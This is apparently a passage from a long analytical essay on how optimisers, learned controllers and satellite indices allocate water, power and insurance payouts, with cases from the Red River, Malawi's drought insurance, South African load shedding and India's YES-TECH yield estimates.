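Grid operators commonly build in one such margin by planning for the loss of any single line or plant, a rule known as N-1. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* tests this approach on a small simulated grid with 14 substations. It compares two search programs that relieve overloaded lines by switching connections. The first considered only the grid's present state, while the second looked for the action that would leave the grid safest if any one line failed. With all lines in service, the first program completed 99.7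 percent of simulated days without a collapse and the second completed 100 percent. When a randomly chosen line was disconnected for four hours, twice a day, the first completed only 82 percent of days and the second 92 percent. The second program took about 4.7 seconds per decision, compared with 0.7 for the first.

A plan can also fail because the optimiser used a simplified model. *Model-Driven Policy Optimization in Differentiable Simulators via Stochastic Exploration* (Aroosh and Taitler, 2026) plots the value of different output levels for two generators. Under the exact rules, which include start-up costs and thresholds, the plot has abrupt jumps and flat areas that make the best levels hard to find. Smoothing the rules makes the search easier but changes which levels are best. With heavy smoothing, a plan that looks optimal may be poor under the real rules, or impossible to carry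 out.

### Why the winning plan disappoints

Planners who compare many plans and choose the one with the highest estimated value tend to overestimate its value, even when each estimate is unbiased. Suppose they compare ten equally good plans, and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The plan they choose is the one with the highest error, which is positive in all but 1 in 1,024 comparisons. On average, they overestimate the chosen plan's value by 1.54 standard deviations.

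The plan with the highest estimated value tends to be worth less than its estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. The overestimate grows with the number of plans compared. When the plans are equally good, it averages 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error for three plans, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand. An optimiser that searches millions of possibilities is therefore especially likely to choose a plan that its model overrates.

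The effect shrinks when the plans truly differ, because a plan that is far better than the rest will usually be chosen for its true value. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of their simulated figures, but this pattern held. The effect also shrinks when the plans share the same errors. A runoff forecast that is too high, for example, may inflate the estimated value of every plan without changing their order. When the errors in the ten estimates have a correlation of 0.75, picking the plan with the highest estimate adds an overestimate of only 0.77, although any error common to all the plans remains.

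As a remedy, Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which combine new evidence with what was already known. In the simplest version, planners pull each estimate towards the average for plans of that kind:

adjusted value = m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (estimate − m),

where m is the average true value of such plans, τ is the standard deviation of their true values, and σ is the standard deviation of the estimation error. If τ and σ are equal, the planners believe half of any apparent advantage. If the plans are really all equally good, τ is zero and the advantage vanishes. The hard part is choosing τ, which planners have to judge from experience with similar plans.

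A cruder check is to score the chosen plan again on data that wasn't used to choose it. This removes the optimistic bias that comes from picking the best-scoring plan, but if the same faulty model generated both sets of data, the second score will be wrong too.

### Learned controllers outside their training conditions

A learned controller may also encounter a situation not covered in its training. It will still return an action, and that action may not indicate that the situation is new.

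Researchers usually test a controller on cases held out from training. Good results show that it hasn't merely memorised the training data, but they are much weaker evidence of how it will handle a drought, a line failure or a pattern of demand unlike anything in that data.

The water tests in *Gym4ReaL* (Salaorni, De Paola and colleagues, 2025) are of this kind. The researchers trained a controller for a simulated dam, based on Lake Como in northern Italy, on 52 years of daily records and tested it on the following 13 years. The controller had to meet daily demand without letting the lake overflow or run too low. It outscored four simple rules and avoided overflows much more effectively. But the rules were easy to beat: one released a random amount, two released a constant amount and the last followed a moving average of past demand. A comparison with what the lake's human operators did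 would have been a harder test, and the records would have allowed it. Testing on later years exposes the controller to any gradual change in the climate, but nobody selected those years for being unusual.

Salaorni and colleagues also trained a controller to switch two pumps in Anytown, a model water network with 22 junctions and two tanks. It kept supply closer to demand than the network's default rules did, and its results varied little between runs. The test used new demand patterns, but they came from the same categories of normal, stressful and extreme weeks as the training patterns, so even the extreme weeks resembled ones the controller had trained on. In a third test, a controller for a household battery earned more on average than simple rules did, but its results varied widely. The researchers warn that good scores in their simulators don't guarantee good performance in real use.

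Research on power grids has gone further, largely because of the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions. The French grid operator RTE created them to test whether learned controllers could help run future grids, according to *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2025). A controller has to keep a simulated grid running as demand and generation change, mostly by switching lines and connections.

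Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, trained controllers on the 14-substation grid from the first competition, using scenarios of 8,064 steps, or four weeks. With no controller, the grid kept running for 10.5 percent of the steps on average. One standard learning method did worse, at 1.1 percent. A strong earlier method reached 91.8 percent, and the best new controller, which looked ahead through possible moves as AlphaZero does, reached 98.4 percent.

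Those tests used a held-out tenth of the same collection of scenarios, on the same grid, so they repeated the training conditions. The scores are averages of the best result reached during each of four training runs, so they are probably slightly too high because of the optimiser's curse.

The controller's brittleness depends partly on when it acts and what it is rewarded for. The standard version stepped in only when a line reached 98 percent of its capacity. The winning version earned the same reward for every step that the grid survived, however heavily loaded its lines were. That reward gave no direct incentive to preserve spare capacity, and the test did not show how much this would matter on an unfamiliar grid. More complicated rewards, including one that gave credit for spare capacity, did worse on this benchmark. Much of the success also came from the search through simulated futures,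 which kept the grid running for about 90 percent of the steps even without learned guidance. Zetto and colleagues conclude that a reliable controller needs engineers' rules as well as learning.

*Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* did test unfamiliar conditions. The researchers trained neural networks to copy the choices of the two search programs described above, using examples from the complete grid and six versions of it, each missing a different line. They then tested the networks with either of two other lines removed. They compared a plain neural network with a graph network, whose structure follows the grid's connections.

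| Controller | Days completed, outages seen in training | Days completed, new outages |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 47% | 54% |
| N-1 search program | 92% | 93% |
| Plain neural network | 86% | 84% |
| Graph network | 88% | 88% |
| Graph network that simulates each action first | 91% | 91% |
| Graph network, with N-1 search for overloads | 95% | 95% |
| Graph network trained on the new outages | not tested | 93% |

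The graph network completed 88 percent of days with outages it had not been trained on, while a graph network trained on those outages completed 93 percent. Unfamiliarity therefore lowered the share of days completed by about five percentage points. This loss does not show up when the first network's results on new and familiar outages are compared, because the new outages were easier. Even a grid with no controller got through more days with them.

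The accuracy of the networks' individual choices fell much more. The plain network matched the search program's choice 77 percent of the time on the familiar grids but only 35 percent on the new ones. The graph network fell from 79 to 65 percent. Many of these mismatches did no harm, probably because several actions would often have worked. The experiment covered one type of surprise on a very small grid, so it can't show how either network would perform under, say, a new pattern of generation and a failed line on the same day.

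*Topology-Aware Reinforcement Learning over Graphs for Resilient Power Distribution Networks* (2026) also tested a controller on new scenarios, in this case one that restores local grids after outages. It reports better results than another learned controller on 100 scenarios in each of three samples. This comparison measures the benefit of the new design more than the risk from unexpected conditions.

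Engineers can protect against unfamiliar states without predicting them. In the grid experiment, simulating each proposed action before taking it raised the graph network's score from 88 to 91 percent under the new outages. With this check, each decision took about 0.016 seconds, still far less than the search program's 4.7 seconds. The check's benefit depends on how accurate the simulator is.

Another option is to limit what the learned part can do. Kwon, Park and Kim (2026), in *Degradation-Aware Pumping Control of Variable-Speed Pumped Storage via Residual Reinforcement Learning*, designed a controller for a plant that stores energy by pumping water uphill. A conventional controller, which engineers can audit, keeps the plant at the agreed average power in each five-minute period. The learned part adjusts only the pump's speed, within a range narrow enough for the conventional controller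 to compensate for any adjustment. In simulations, this design cut an index of wear by up to about 56 percent under the most demanding schedule, compared with running at a fixed speed, but it tracked the power target slightly less accurately. The limit on the learned part should hold even in states absent from training, provided that the engineers have modelled the plant correctly.

### One river, four definitions of a good plan

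Even with correct climate assumptions and an accurate model, an optimiser can produce a dangerous plan if planners badly translate their aims into mathematics. Quinn, Reed and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this in *Rival framings* for the Red River in Vietnam. Its four largest reservoirs generate electricity, supply farms and protect the capital, Hanoi, which lies behind dikes 13.4 metres high. Full reservoirs produce more power because the water falls further, but they leave less room to catch a flood.

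The researchers stated the same planning problem in four ways and optimised the reservoirs' operating rules for each:

- The worst-case version simulated 50 periods of 20 years. It judged a policy by average power output, water shortage and flood damage in whichever period was worst for each.
- The first-percentile version simulated 1,000 single years and judged a policy by its one-in-a-hundred bad year. It also required the dikes to hold back a 100-year flood, meaning one with a 1 percent chance of occurring in any year.
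- The expected-value version kept that flood requirement but judged power and water supply by their averages.
- The last version was the same as the expected-value one, except that it also tried to reduce the swings in power output from year to year.

The researchers designed the worst-case version to reflect the Vietnamese agriculture ministry's preference for cautious policies, especially on floods. In its formula, damage rose extremely steeply once the water at Hanoi passed 11.25 metres. Several of the resulting policies still let a 100-year flood overtop the dikes, although they did well on hydropower.

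Averaging caused this. One terrible flood in a 20-year period can have little effect on the average if most years are dry, and a policy with frequent small floods can have the same average damage as one with a rare disaster. One compromise policy from this version kept the large reservoirs high to generate power and left a much smaller one to provide flood protection. The large reservoirs could then fill and spill while the small one still had space. A compromise policy from the first-percentile version released water as the reservoirs filled, so Hanoi had moderately high water more often but a lower risk of severe flooding.

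Quinn and colleagues then retested every policy on 100 times as many simulated flows. Under the expected-value version, flood levels were higher than in the original optimisation, which suggests that the policies had been fitted too closely to the original flows. Policies from the first-percentile version continued to perform well. The worst-case scores for flood damage became much worse for all policies, and their ranking changed. These scores depend on the single worst of 50 periods, and a larger sample is likely to contain a worse one.

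The study kept the statistics of the river's flow constant, so these results did not depend on a change in the climate. They show that planners should test a policy against definitions of success other than the one used to design it. The choice of definition also shifts risk between Hanoi's residents and electricity users, so it isn't purely technical.

### What robustness costs

Robust planning looks for a plan that performs acceptably across many possible futures instead of one that is best in the expected future. One version, robust optimisation, picks the plan whose worst result is least bad. Another uses regret, which is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best plan for that future would have done. Planners choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest. If C(Q, s) is the cost of promising Q units of water in climate s, the two methods

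minimise maxₛ C(Q, s) and minimise maxₛ [C(Q, s) − C*(s)],

where C*(s) is the lowest cost achievable in climate s.

The hypothetical water authority faced this kind of choice when it couldn't tell whether its climate had become drier. The table uses the same costs and climates as before and adds two promises between 55 and 83 units.

| Promise | How the authority chose it | Average cost, old climate | Average cost, dried climate | Largest regret |
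|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83 units | Best for the old climate | 28 | 65 | 23 |
| 69 units | Smallest largest regret | 34 | 47 | 6 |
| 58 units | Least bad worst result | 43 | 42 | 15 |
| 55 units | Best for the dried climate | 46 | 42 | 18 |

A promise of 69 units is close to the best choice for both climates, though not the best for either. If the old climate continues, this protection raises the authority's average cost from 28 to 34 a year, and farmers can count on 14 fewer units when they plant. Robust optimisation guards more strictly against the worst result, but its cost in ordinary years is considerably higher.

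The Red River study found a similar trade-off. The first-percentile policies protected Hanoi and produced steadier power, but their average hydropower output was lower than that of the expected-value policies. Policies that minimised variation directly did even worse, and the steadiest of them produced only about as much power on average as the first-percentile policies did in a one-in-a-hundred bad year. Penalising all variation discourages unusually good years as well as bad ones, whereas optimising for the first percentile targets only the bad ones.

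Reserve margins are simpler to explain and check than either method. A grid operator keeps part of a line's capacity free, or a dam operator holds back some water, and the cost is easy to calculate. But the margin has to suit the likely problem. For example, spare generating capacity doesn't help if the transmission line has failed.

Analysts stress-test a plan by keeping it fixed and looking for futures in which it fails. They don't have to agree on how likely each future is, but someone must still decide which failures are serious enough to fix. Quinn, Reed and colleagues (2018) ran such a test for the Red River in *Exploring how changing monsoonal dynamics and human pressures challenge multireservoir management*. They found that flood risk could grow in several ways besides a change in average flow. A stronger monsoon and greater variation between years also made the conflicts between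 flood protection, power and farming harder to resolve. A test that only raised or lowered average flow could have missed these dangers.

More computing power won't settle which futures a plan should be tested against. In *Climate adaptation as a control problem*, Herman, Quinn and colleagues (2020) reviewed methods for planning water systems under climate change and concluded that uncertainty about the climate and human behaviour prevents planners from identifying a single optimal policy.

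The futures that planners consider can matter as much as the method they use. Suppose one adviser persuades the water authority to consider a third climate, with a mean supply of only 60 units and a standard deviation of 30. The promise that minimises the largest regret then falls from 69 units to about 58. If the old climate continues, this lower promise raises the average yearly cost from 34 to 43.

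## What the system is told to value and how it measures need

Once the water authority has decided what to promise, it still has to divide the water. It can pursue the wrong goal, for example by maximising crop sales when the region's leaders wanted to keep as many farms as possible in business. It can also pursue the right goal using a poor measure, such as a rainfall estimate that misses a ruined harvest. Rewriting the objective function can correct the first error but not the second, which requires better data, such as more accurate satellite measurements.

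### Six ways to divide the same water

Suppose the authority promises 83 units. After the city takes its 30, the two farm districts have 53 to share. Water is worth more in district A (500 a unit) than in district B (300), so an optimiser that maximises value gives A all 50 units it wants and B the remaining 3. The farm deliveries are then worth 25,900. Equal shares of 26.5 units would be worth 21,200, about 18 percent less. The table adds four other rules.

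| Rule | District A | District B | Value of farm water | Loss compared with the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise value | 50 | 3 | 25,900 | none |
| Guarantee each district 15 units, then maximise value | 38 | 15 | 23,500 | 9% |
| Leave 10 units in the river, then maximise value | 43 | 0 | 21,500 | 17% |
| Equal water | 26.5 | 26.5 | 21,200 | 18% |
| Equal income from water | 19.9 | 33.1 | 19,875 | 23% |
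| Oldest right first, if B holds it | 3 | 50 | 16,500 | 36% |

Under seniority rules, common in the western United States, the holder of the oldest water right receives their full share before the next holder gets anything. Seniority produces exactly the optimiser's plan if A's farmers arrived first, and the reverse if B's did. Farmers with old rights value the rule because they know their place in the queue before they plant an orchard.

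Protecting the worst-off means making the smallest share as large as possible, but planners have to choose what to measure. If they measure water, the districts get equal deliveries, but if they measure income, B gets more water to make up for its less valuable crops. If B has three times as many farming households as A, equal income per household requires 44.2 units of water for B and 8.8 for A, and the total value falls to about 17,700.

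A minimum entitlement guarantees each user some amount, such as enough to keep fruit trees alive through a drought, and lets the optimiser distribute the rest. It reduces total value less than the other alternatives here. Reserving water for the river reduces it more, because B has only 3 units to give up and the other 7 have to come from A.

Serving the city first was also a choice. If both districts held older rights than the city, they could take all 83 units and leave the city with none. The farm water would then be worth at least 31,500, more than under any rule in the table.

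### What an optimiser can settle

Choosing among these rules is a political decision, because they differ on what the water is for and who has a claim to it. More data would not settle either question. A programmer who accepts value maximisation as the default has also made this decision, possibly without anyone noticing.

Optimisation still helps, because it shows how much each rule lowers the total value. Solvers for linear problems calculate a shadow price for every constraint, which is how much the best achievable total would rise if the constraint were loosened by one unit. In this basin, each unit guaranteed to B beyond the first 3 lowers the total by 200, the difference between the two districts' values per unit. The 15-unit minimum therefore lowers it by 12 × 200 = 2,400. Leaving water in the river lowers it by 300 for each of the first 3 units and 500 for each one after that. Elected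 officials can then debate whether a 15-unit minimum is worth losing 2,400, which is easier than debating whether it would ruin the region.

Planners might instead try to make the objective function fairer by counting B's income more heavily, perhaps because its farmers are poorer. In a linear problem, any weight below 1.67 (500 divided by 300) leaves the plan unchanged, and any weight above it gives B 50 units and A 3. To reach a compromise, planners need a guaranteed minimum, or a value per unit that falls as a district receives more.

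Trade can also separate who owns the water from where it goes. If B holds the older right and may lease its water, A's farmers could rent 47 units at 400 each. The water would go where the optimiser would have sent it, but B would earn 19,700 instead of the 900 it earns under the optimiser's plan without trade, and A would earn 6,200 instead of 25,000. The calculation leaves out B's farm workers and shopkeepers, who lose work or business when fields lie idle and may receive none of the rent.

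### Equal outages and unequal harm

Equal shares can do unequal harm when some users have alternatives. South Africa's power cuts are a well-measured example. Between 2019 and 2024, the state power company, Eskom, often couldn't meet demand because its old coal plants kept breaking down, so it disconnected areas in turn, a practice known as load shedding. It used a fixed timetable and no AI. Eskom declared a stage based on the size of the shortage, and published schedules showed when each zone would lose power. The timetable was designed to give every zone the same number of hours without electricity over a month. In 2023, Eskom shed load on 332 days, and households lost power for about five hours a day on average.

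Mosillo (2025), in *The Inequitable Impact of Equal Rationing*, matched the schedules with nightly satellite images of 7,274 urban neighbourhoods. Outage hours did not depend on a neighbourhood's income. But during an outage, light fell by 35 percent in the richest neighbourhoods and by an additional 27 percent in neighbourhoods where half the residents had low incomes.

Private generators probably explain much of the gap. It shrank when diesel was expensive, as it would if richer households ran their generators less when fuel cost more. In the least poor neighbourhoods, 23 percent of people reported having solar panels or generators, compared with 3 percent in poor ones. A small home solar system cost between 1.1 and 2.4 times the median annual income. Night light is an imperfect measure of harm because the satellite passes between midnight and 2 a.m., so it can't detect a shop's refrigerated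 food spoiling at noon.

Researchers also disagree about whether exposure to load shedding was equal. *The Unequal Distribution of Blackouts During South Africa's Energy Crisis*, a conference paper from August 2026, reports that municipalities with more poverty and less electrification had worse load shedding in 2022 and 2023. The findings may conflict partly because Mosillo studied only urban neighbourhoods. If poorer places did have longer cuts, the total harm was even more unequal than the light measurements suggest.

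More than 4.5 million customers in Texas lost power during a winter storm in February 2021, largely because utilities disconnected areas to prevent the whole grid from collapsing. *The inequitable distribution of power interruptions during the 2021 Texas winter storm* (Shah, 2023) used satellite images to estimate who lost power. Areas with large minority populations were 1.5 to 3 times as likely to have outages as mainly white areas. Higher-income areas were also more likely to lose power, so low income doesn't explain the pattern. These correlations don't establish a cause.

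On the morning of 16 February, 62 to 77 percent of customers had no power in two East Austin ZIP codes that have historically been home to low-income Black and Latino residents. In neighbouring downtown Austin, 8 percent had no power, according to E&E News' *Utility data reveals uneven toll of Texas blackouts*.

Texas law gives areas with hospitals, fire stations and water plants priority in keeping their power, but this has too small an effect to account for the disparity. Among poor and middle-income areas, mainly white ones had over four times as many of these facilities per person as areas with more minority residents, according to the Rockefeller Foundation, which published an earlier version of the analysis. But Shah found that having such a facility nearby reduced the chance of an outage by only about 16 percent.

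Smart meters let a utility cap each home's power during a shortage instead of cutting off some homes completely. A home that would otherwise use x kilowatts gets min(x, κ), where κ is the cap. Suppose nine homes draw 1 kilowatt each and a tenth draws 11, and the utility has to save 4 of the 20 kilowatts. Random blackouts would have to cut off two homes on average. A cap of 7 kilowatts would save the same amount and affect only the largest user. Reducing every home's power by a fifth would also save 4 kilowatts, but it would affect all ten.

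In *Smart Power Limits*, Reguant and Wagner (2026) simulated such caps with data from more than a million Spanish households. A uniform cap affected fewer households than blackouts that saved the same amount of power, and the burden fell mostly on heavy users, who tended to have higher incomes. Caps set in proportion to the maximum power each household paid for affected more households and put more of the burden on poorer ones. But generous uniform caps mainly affect homes with electric heating, whose residents may badly need the power in a cold spell. The simulations leave out batteries or generators that households might buy in response.

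### Malawi's drought insurance

In 2015 the government of Malawi clearly wanted to have money for food aid if drought ruined the harvest. It paid a premium of $4.7 million to insure the 2015–16 season with African Risk Capacity (ARC), an insurer linked to the African Union, but the measurement of need failed.

ARC's software, Africa RiskView, is a crop and rainfall model with fixed assumptions. It uses satellite rainfall data to estimate whether a reference crop got enough water, then estimates how many people a shortfall would affect and what helping them would cost. Malawi's policy would pay only if drought affected more than 1.39 million people and the response cost more than $58.58 million, with a maximum payment of $30 million. These terms come from *The wrong model for resilience* (Reeves, 2017), a highly critical report for the charity ActionAid.

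Malawi's president declared a state of emergency in April 2016. In May, a government assessment supported by UN agencies and charities found that 6.5 million people would need food aid. The model estimated that 20,594 people were affected, all in two central districts, and the policy paid nothing. Field studies, however, found the south worst hit.

The two figures don't measure quite the same thing. Malawi's previous harvest had also been poor and food prices had risen, and the model left out both. But those differences could hardly explain a gap of more than 300-fold.

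African Risk Capacity (2016) found that its satellite rainfall data agreed with Malawi's rain gauges. The error was the model's assumption that farmers grew maize that takes 120 to 140 days to mature, when many had switched to a type that takes 90. In a shorter season, later rain has less chance to make up for a dry spell when the plants most need water. According to Reeves, researchers at a university in Lilongwe found that 60 percent of the maize was the faster-maturing type. Correcting the assumption raised the estimate from 20,594 people to about 2 million, enough to trigger a payment.

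On 14 November 2016, ARC announced that it was processing a payout of about $8.1 million and expected to release it by the end of the month. Reeves reports that the money arrived in January 2017. Malawi's plan had relied on a payment in May so that food distribution could start by August. By the time the money arrived, the government had been looking for other funds for months. The payout covered about 2 percent of the response's estimated cost of $395 million, though even the maximum payment would have covered less than 8 percent.

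Accounts differ on how the reversal came about. A senior Malawian official told Reeves that ARC's staff had refused to review the decision, so the government had to take its case to the board. ARC said there had been no negotiation, only an agreement to change the reference crop, but confirmed that it had no set procedure for reviewing a payout decision. A single farmer with the same complaint would have had much less chance of a reversal than Malawi's finance ministry, which could keep pressing its case.

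ARC concluded that the model's software was robust and had received a bad input, but Reeves argues that the model needs too many assumptions and leaves out important causes of hunger, including high temperatures and the timing of a dry spell within the growing season. ARC's explanation of the immediate error is convincing, but it doesn't fully answer Reeves's criticism. If one assumption about maize can change the result from 20,594 people to 2 million, somebody needs to check it every season, for example by asking the farmers, who in this case already knew what they had planted.

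The people who adapted the model to Malawi may have chosen the wrong maize because they concentrated on reproducing past droughts, according to an interim ARC analysis that Reeves describes. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Sustainability risks and allocative harms* warns of a similar problem with AI, which it calls transfer context bias. For example, a system developed for large industrial farms may give poor results on small ones. The Malawi model was used in the country it had been adapted for, but farming there had changed.

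Malawi didn't renew the policy for 2016–17. It later bought drought insurance again and received $11.2 million in August 2024 after another severe drought, according to AP's *Malawi receives an insurance payout of $11.2 million for El Nino-linked drought* (2024).

### Basis risk

Basis risk is the risk that an index-based payment won't match the policyholder's actual loss. If a farmer loses L and the policy pays I, the gap is L − I. A positive gap leaves the farmer short, and a negative one means the insurer pays more than the farmer lost.

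The American rainfall insurance for ranchers can fail to pay for a real loss, and it can also pay when there was none. If a ranch's grid square receives 90 percent of its normal rain, a 90 percent policy pays nothing, even if the storms miss the ranch and its grass fails on only 60 percent. In another year the square may get 60 percent while the ranch gets plenty of rain, and the rancher collects a payment without having lost any grass.

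Averaging over a larger area makes the mismatch worse. If half of a country receives 60 percent of its normal rain and the other half 130 percent, the national average is 95 percent, which doesn't look like a drought. Malawi used a national average in an earlier four-year scheme. Reeves reports that the scheme never paid out despite droughts, because enough rain always fell elsewhere to keep the average above the threshold.

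Insurers have good reasons to accept some basis risk. Farmers can't influence the rainfall index, so they gain nothing by neglecting their fields, and the insurer doesn't have to inspect every farm. Reeves recommends a reserve fund for disasters that the index clearly misses and a process for reviewing refusals. That would bring back some of the judgement and bargaining an index avoids. While Malawi was seeking payment, the German government, one of ARC's main funders, insisted that the case must not set a precedent for negotiating payouts when the agreed conditions have not been met.

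### Measuring one farm's water from space

A similar problem arises when a water agency uses satellites to judge whether a farm has stayed within its quota. OpenET, a public system covering the western United States, estimates evapotranspiration, the water that evaporates from the soil or passes into the air through plants. It runs six models on squares of land 30 metres wide. Most of them use the temperature and energy balance of the land surface. OpenET then discards up to two outliers and averages the remaining results.

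OpenET's developers compared its estimates with measurements from 152 ground stations. On cropland, the average monthly error was 17 percent of the water use measured on the ground, and the estimates were about 6 percent too low overall. The average error fell to 13 percent over a growing season and 11 percent over a year, because some of the monthly errors cancelled out. The combined estimate was more accurate on cropland than any of the six models alone. The ground measurements are also uncertain, by perhaps 10 to 30 percent, so errors in the satellite estimates don't account for all of the difference.

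These errors are small enough for the system to be useful in planning, but they can matter a great deal to one farm. In the comparison, the root-mean-square error for a growing season, which gives extra weight to large misses, was 15.5 percent. Suppose a farm has a seasonal quota of 100 units and uses 90. If errors are normally distributed with that spread and no bias, the satellite estimate will put the farm over its quota in about one season out of four. A farm that uses 110 units will appear to be within its quota slightly more often.

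The agency could protect honest farmers by acting only when the estimate is more than 25 percent over the quota. A farm that used exactly its quota would then face a false accusation in about one season in twenty. But the agency would miss around six in ten farms that used 20 percent more than their quota.

Random errors matter much less across a whole irrigation district. With 400 similar farms and independent errors, the error in their average would typically be less than 1 percent. Averaging doesn't remove bias. OpenET's estimates were about 9 percent too low at the four orchard stations and about 5 percent too high at the three vineyard stations. The samples are small, but if the pattern held, a quota based on the estimates would favour orchard owners over grape growers every year. OpenET's developers advise agencies that administer water rights to use the estimates only together with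 other information.

### Satellite yields in Indian crop insurance

India already uses satellite estimates to decide payments to farmers. Its national crop insurance scheme has insured more than 924 million applications since 2016 and paid claims on more than 263 million, according to the Press Information Bureau (2026). Officials traditionally estimated yields through crop-cutting experiments, in which they harvest and weigh the crop from small plots in randomly chosen fields. In July 2023 the government introduced YES-TECH, a framework for estimating yields from satellite images, weather data and models.

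The framework gives the satellite-based estimate a weight of at least 30 percent. Most participating states combine it with crop cutting, but Madhya Pradesh gives it a weight of 100 percent. The state's yield models include machine learning for monsoon soybean and rice and a simpler model of plant growth for winter wheat. A national centre and a committee review the estimates before insurers pay, but nobody inspects each farm.

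The payment for each hectare is

[(threshold yield − actual yield) / threshold yield] × sum insured.

The threshold is the average of the best five of the last seven years' yields, multiplied by a coverage level such as 90 percent. The scheme mostly compares this threshold with yields for a village or group of villages, so a farmer whose own field fails can receive nothing if the neighbours' crops do well.

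The payment depends on how far the actual yield falls below a threshold yield, so a modest error in either can change it greatly. *Implementation of Yield Estimation System based on Technology (YES-TECH) in Madhya Pradesh* (Mahaur and Khurana, 2026) gives an example with a threshold of 999 kilograms per hectare, an actual yield of 750 and a sum insured of 42,000 rupees. The farmer receives about 10,500 rupees. If the satellite estimate of the yield were 20 percent too high, the payment would fall to about 4,200 rupees, a loss of 60 percent. Staff at insurance companies told Mahaur and Khurana that errors of 20 to 30 percent were possible.

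Farmers in Madhya Pradesh protested against low crop insurance payments in 2024–25. In the districts of Bhopal, Sehore and Vidisha, claims paid for the monsoon season fell from 2.18 billion rupees in 2018 to 552 million in 2024, according to Down To Earth (2026). Payments for the winter season fell even more steeply. These totals can't show that YES-TECH's satellite-based estimates were wrong, because harvests differed between the years and the system began only in 2023, after a pilot in 2022.

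Mahaur and Khurana interviewed about 50 farmers in those districts, as well as officials and insurers. Large soybean growers complained that satellites couldn't detect empty pods on a plant that looked healthy, and a local agricultural officer confirmed several cases of empty pods. District officials described two farmers with adjacent fields of the same size and similar losses who received 40,000 and 60,000 rupees. The officials said they had too little information about the estimates to answer complaints. But many wheat and rice farmers were satisfied, mainly because payments now came on time.

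Insurers blamed the lower payments on past cheating. Under the old system, they said, influential farmers persuaded local officials to record low yields, which raised payments at first but lowered the threshold for later years. In Mahaur and Khurana's example, a history of understated yields lowers the threshold from 999 to about 762 kilograms. A harvest of 750 kilograms then brings a payment of about 680 rupees instead of 10,500.

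Mahaur and Khurana accept this as the main reason for the fall. It is plausible, but their interviews couldn't test it, and insurers benefit from an explanation that doesn't blame the technology. The state trained its machine-learning models on the old crop-cutting records. If the models had learned the same understated yields, their new estimates would be too low as well, and the two errors would largely cancel out in the formula. The explanation therefore works only if the models avoided much of the bias in their training data. Field checks may have helped with that, though district officials said staff sometimes did them just to meet targets.

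There is little published evidence of how accurate the satellite estimates are. Haryana's state space agency reports that its own estimates are 75 to 95 percent accurate (HSAC 2026). Even 95 percent would be an average, with large errors in some villages. The government told the Parliament of India that nobody had reported a dispute over the 2023 monsoon season, but that doesn't show that the yield estimates were right. Experts at a discussion covered by Down To Earth called for independent assessment of the satellite estimates. Assessors would need data from carefully supervised harvests that the modellers had not used for training.

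### The record of human inspection

Defenders of the satellites can fairly argue that crop cutting was never a reliable standard, because inspectors can choose the wrong plot, measure it badly or misjudge the loss. The work is also slow, since officials need around 8 to 24 cuttings for each crop in each insured area, or more than a million a year across India. Some farmers used to wait several years for their claims to be paid.

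Local inspection also gave officials power over payments. Smallholders told Mahaur and Khurana that large farmers used friendships with village land officers and politicians to obtain generous claims. District officials described payments where no crop had failed. They also said that some farmers overstated their yields to collect more from a separate price-support scheme, whereas the crop-loss payments rewarded understating them.

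Replacing inspectors with satellites doesn't necessarily help the farmers whom inspectors neglected. One farmer in Vidisha said that the land officer's relatives had regularly received money while his own losses went unreported, and that he still received nothing under the satellite system. But state officials said that farmers in some rice-growing areas, such as Jabalpur district, had begun to receive claim payments after years without any.

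Combining the two methods can reduce error if they fail for different reasons. Suppose crop cutting and satellite estimates each have a typical error of 20 percent, and the errors are independent. A blend of 70 percent crop cutting and 30 percent satellite has a typical error of about 15 percent. Much of that benefit disappears if the satellite model was trained on faulty crop cuttings, because the errors are no longer independent. The blend also gives limited protection against favouritism. If an official understates a village's yield by 30 percent and the satellite estimate is correct, the combined figure is still 21 percent too low.

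## Whether a central allocator can know enough

Village inspections and satellite estimates are both ways of getting facts from a field to an office. Critics of central planning have long argued that some of the most important facts can't reach the office, however good the instruments become. If they are right, an authority with a fair objective function and accurate satellites could still send water to the wrong place.

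### Hayek's argument

The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, was answering colleagues who thought a planning board could run an economy. He granted that dividing resources is a problem of pure logic once someone has all the relevant facts. The optimiser in the hypothetical river basin solves a problem of this kind. Hayek denied that any planner could have all the facts to enter. His argument has four steps:

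1. Using resources well depends on knowing particular circumstances, such as which machine is standing idle this week.
2. This knowledge is scattered among many people, and nobody can express much of it as statistics.
3. Circumstances keep changing, so a central board can't collect the knowledge, combine it and issue orders in time.
4. Prices let people act on one another's knowledge without anyone collecting it.

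Hayek illustrates the last step with tin. If a source of tin disappears or someone finds a new use for the metal, its price rises and users economise without needing to know which of the two happened.

Hayek also objected that statistics lump together things that differ in important ways. Suppose the water authority's figure of 300 a unit for district B is a correct average of 10 units worth 900 each, which would save young fruit trees, and 40 units worth 150 each, which would go to annual crops. With 53 units to share, the optimiser still gives A 50 and B 3. Even if B's farmers put all 3 units on the trees, the farm water is worth only 27,700. Giving the trees 10 units and A the other 43 would make it worth 30,500, so the authority loses 2,800 by relying on the average, even though the average is correct.

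The authority could reach the better plan by auctioning the 53 units. The price would settle at 500, the fruit growers would buy 10 units and A's farmers would buy the rest. No official would need to know that the trees existed. But the growers would need 5,000, and poor growers might not have it.

### Soil and electricity meters

The argument's strength depends on the resource. In irrigation, local conditions matter a great deal. A farmer may know that one corner of a field is sandy and dries out in three days, while the clay next to it stays moist for two weeks. A grid operator needs much less detail to balance supply and demand. A kilowatt used by a bakery loads a line just as much as one used by the gym next door, so totals for each part of the network are enough.

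Electricity demand is as scattered as knowledge of soil, but meters turn it into numbers that a computer can add up. Soil is harder to measure. A sensor records moisture only where it is buried, and OpenET's satellite estimates show how much water a field has used, but not how much the crop would gain from more. Some of a farmer's judgement is also difficult to put into words, though this point is easy to overstate. In Malawi, the insurer could have asked farmers which maize they had planted.

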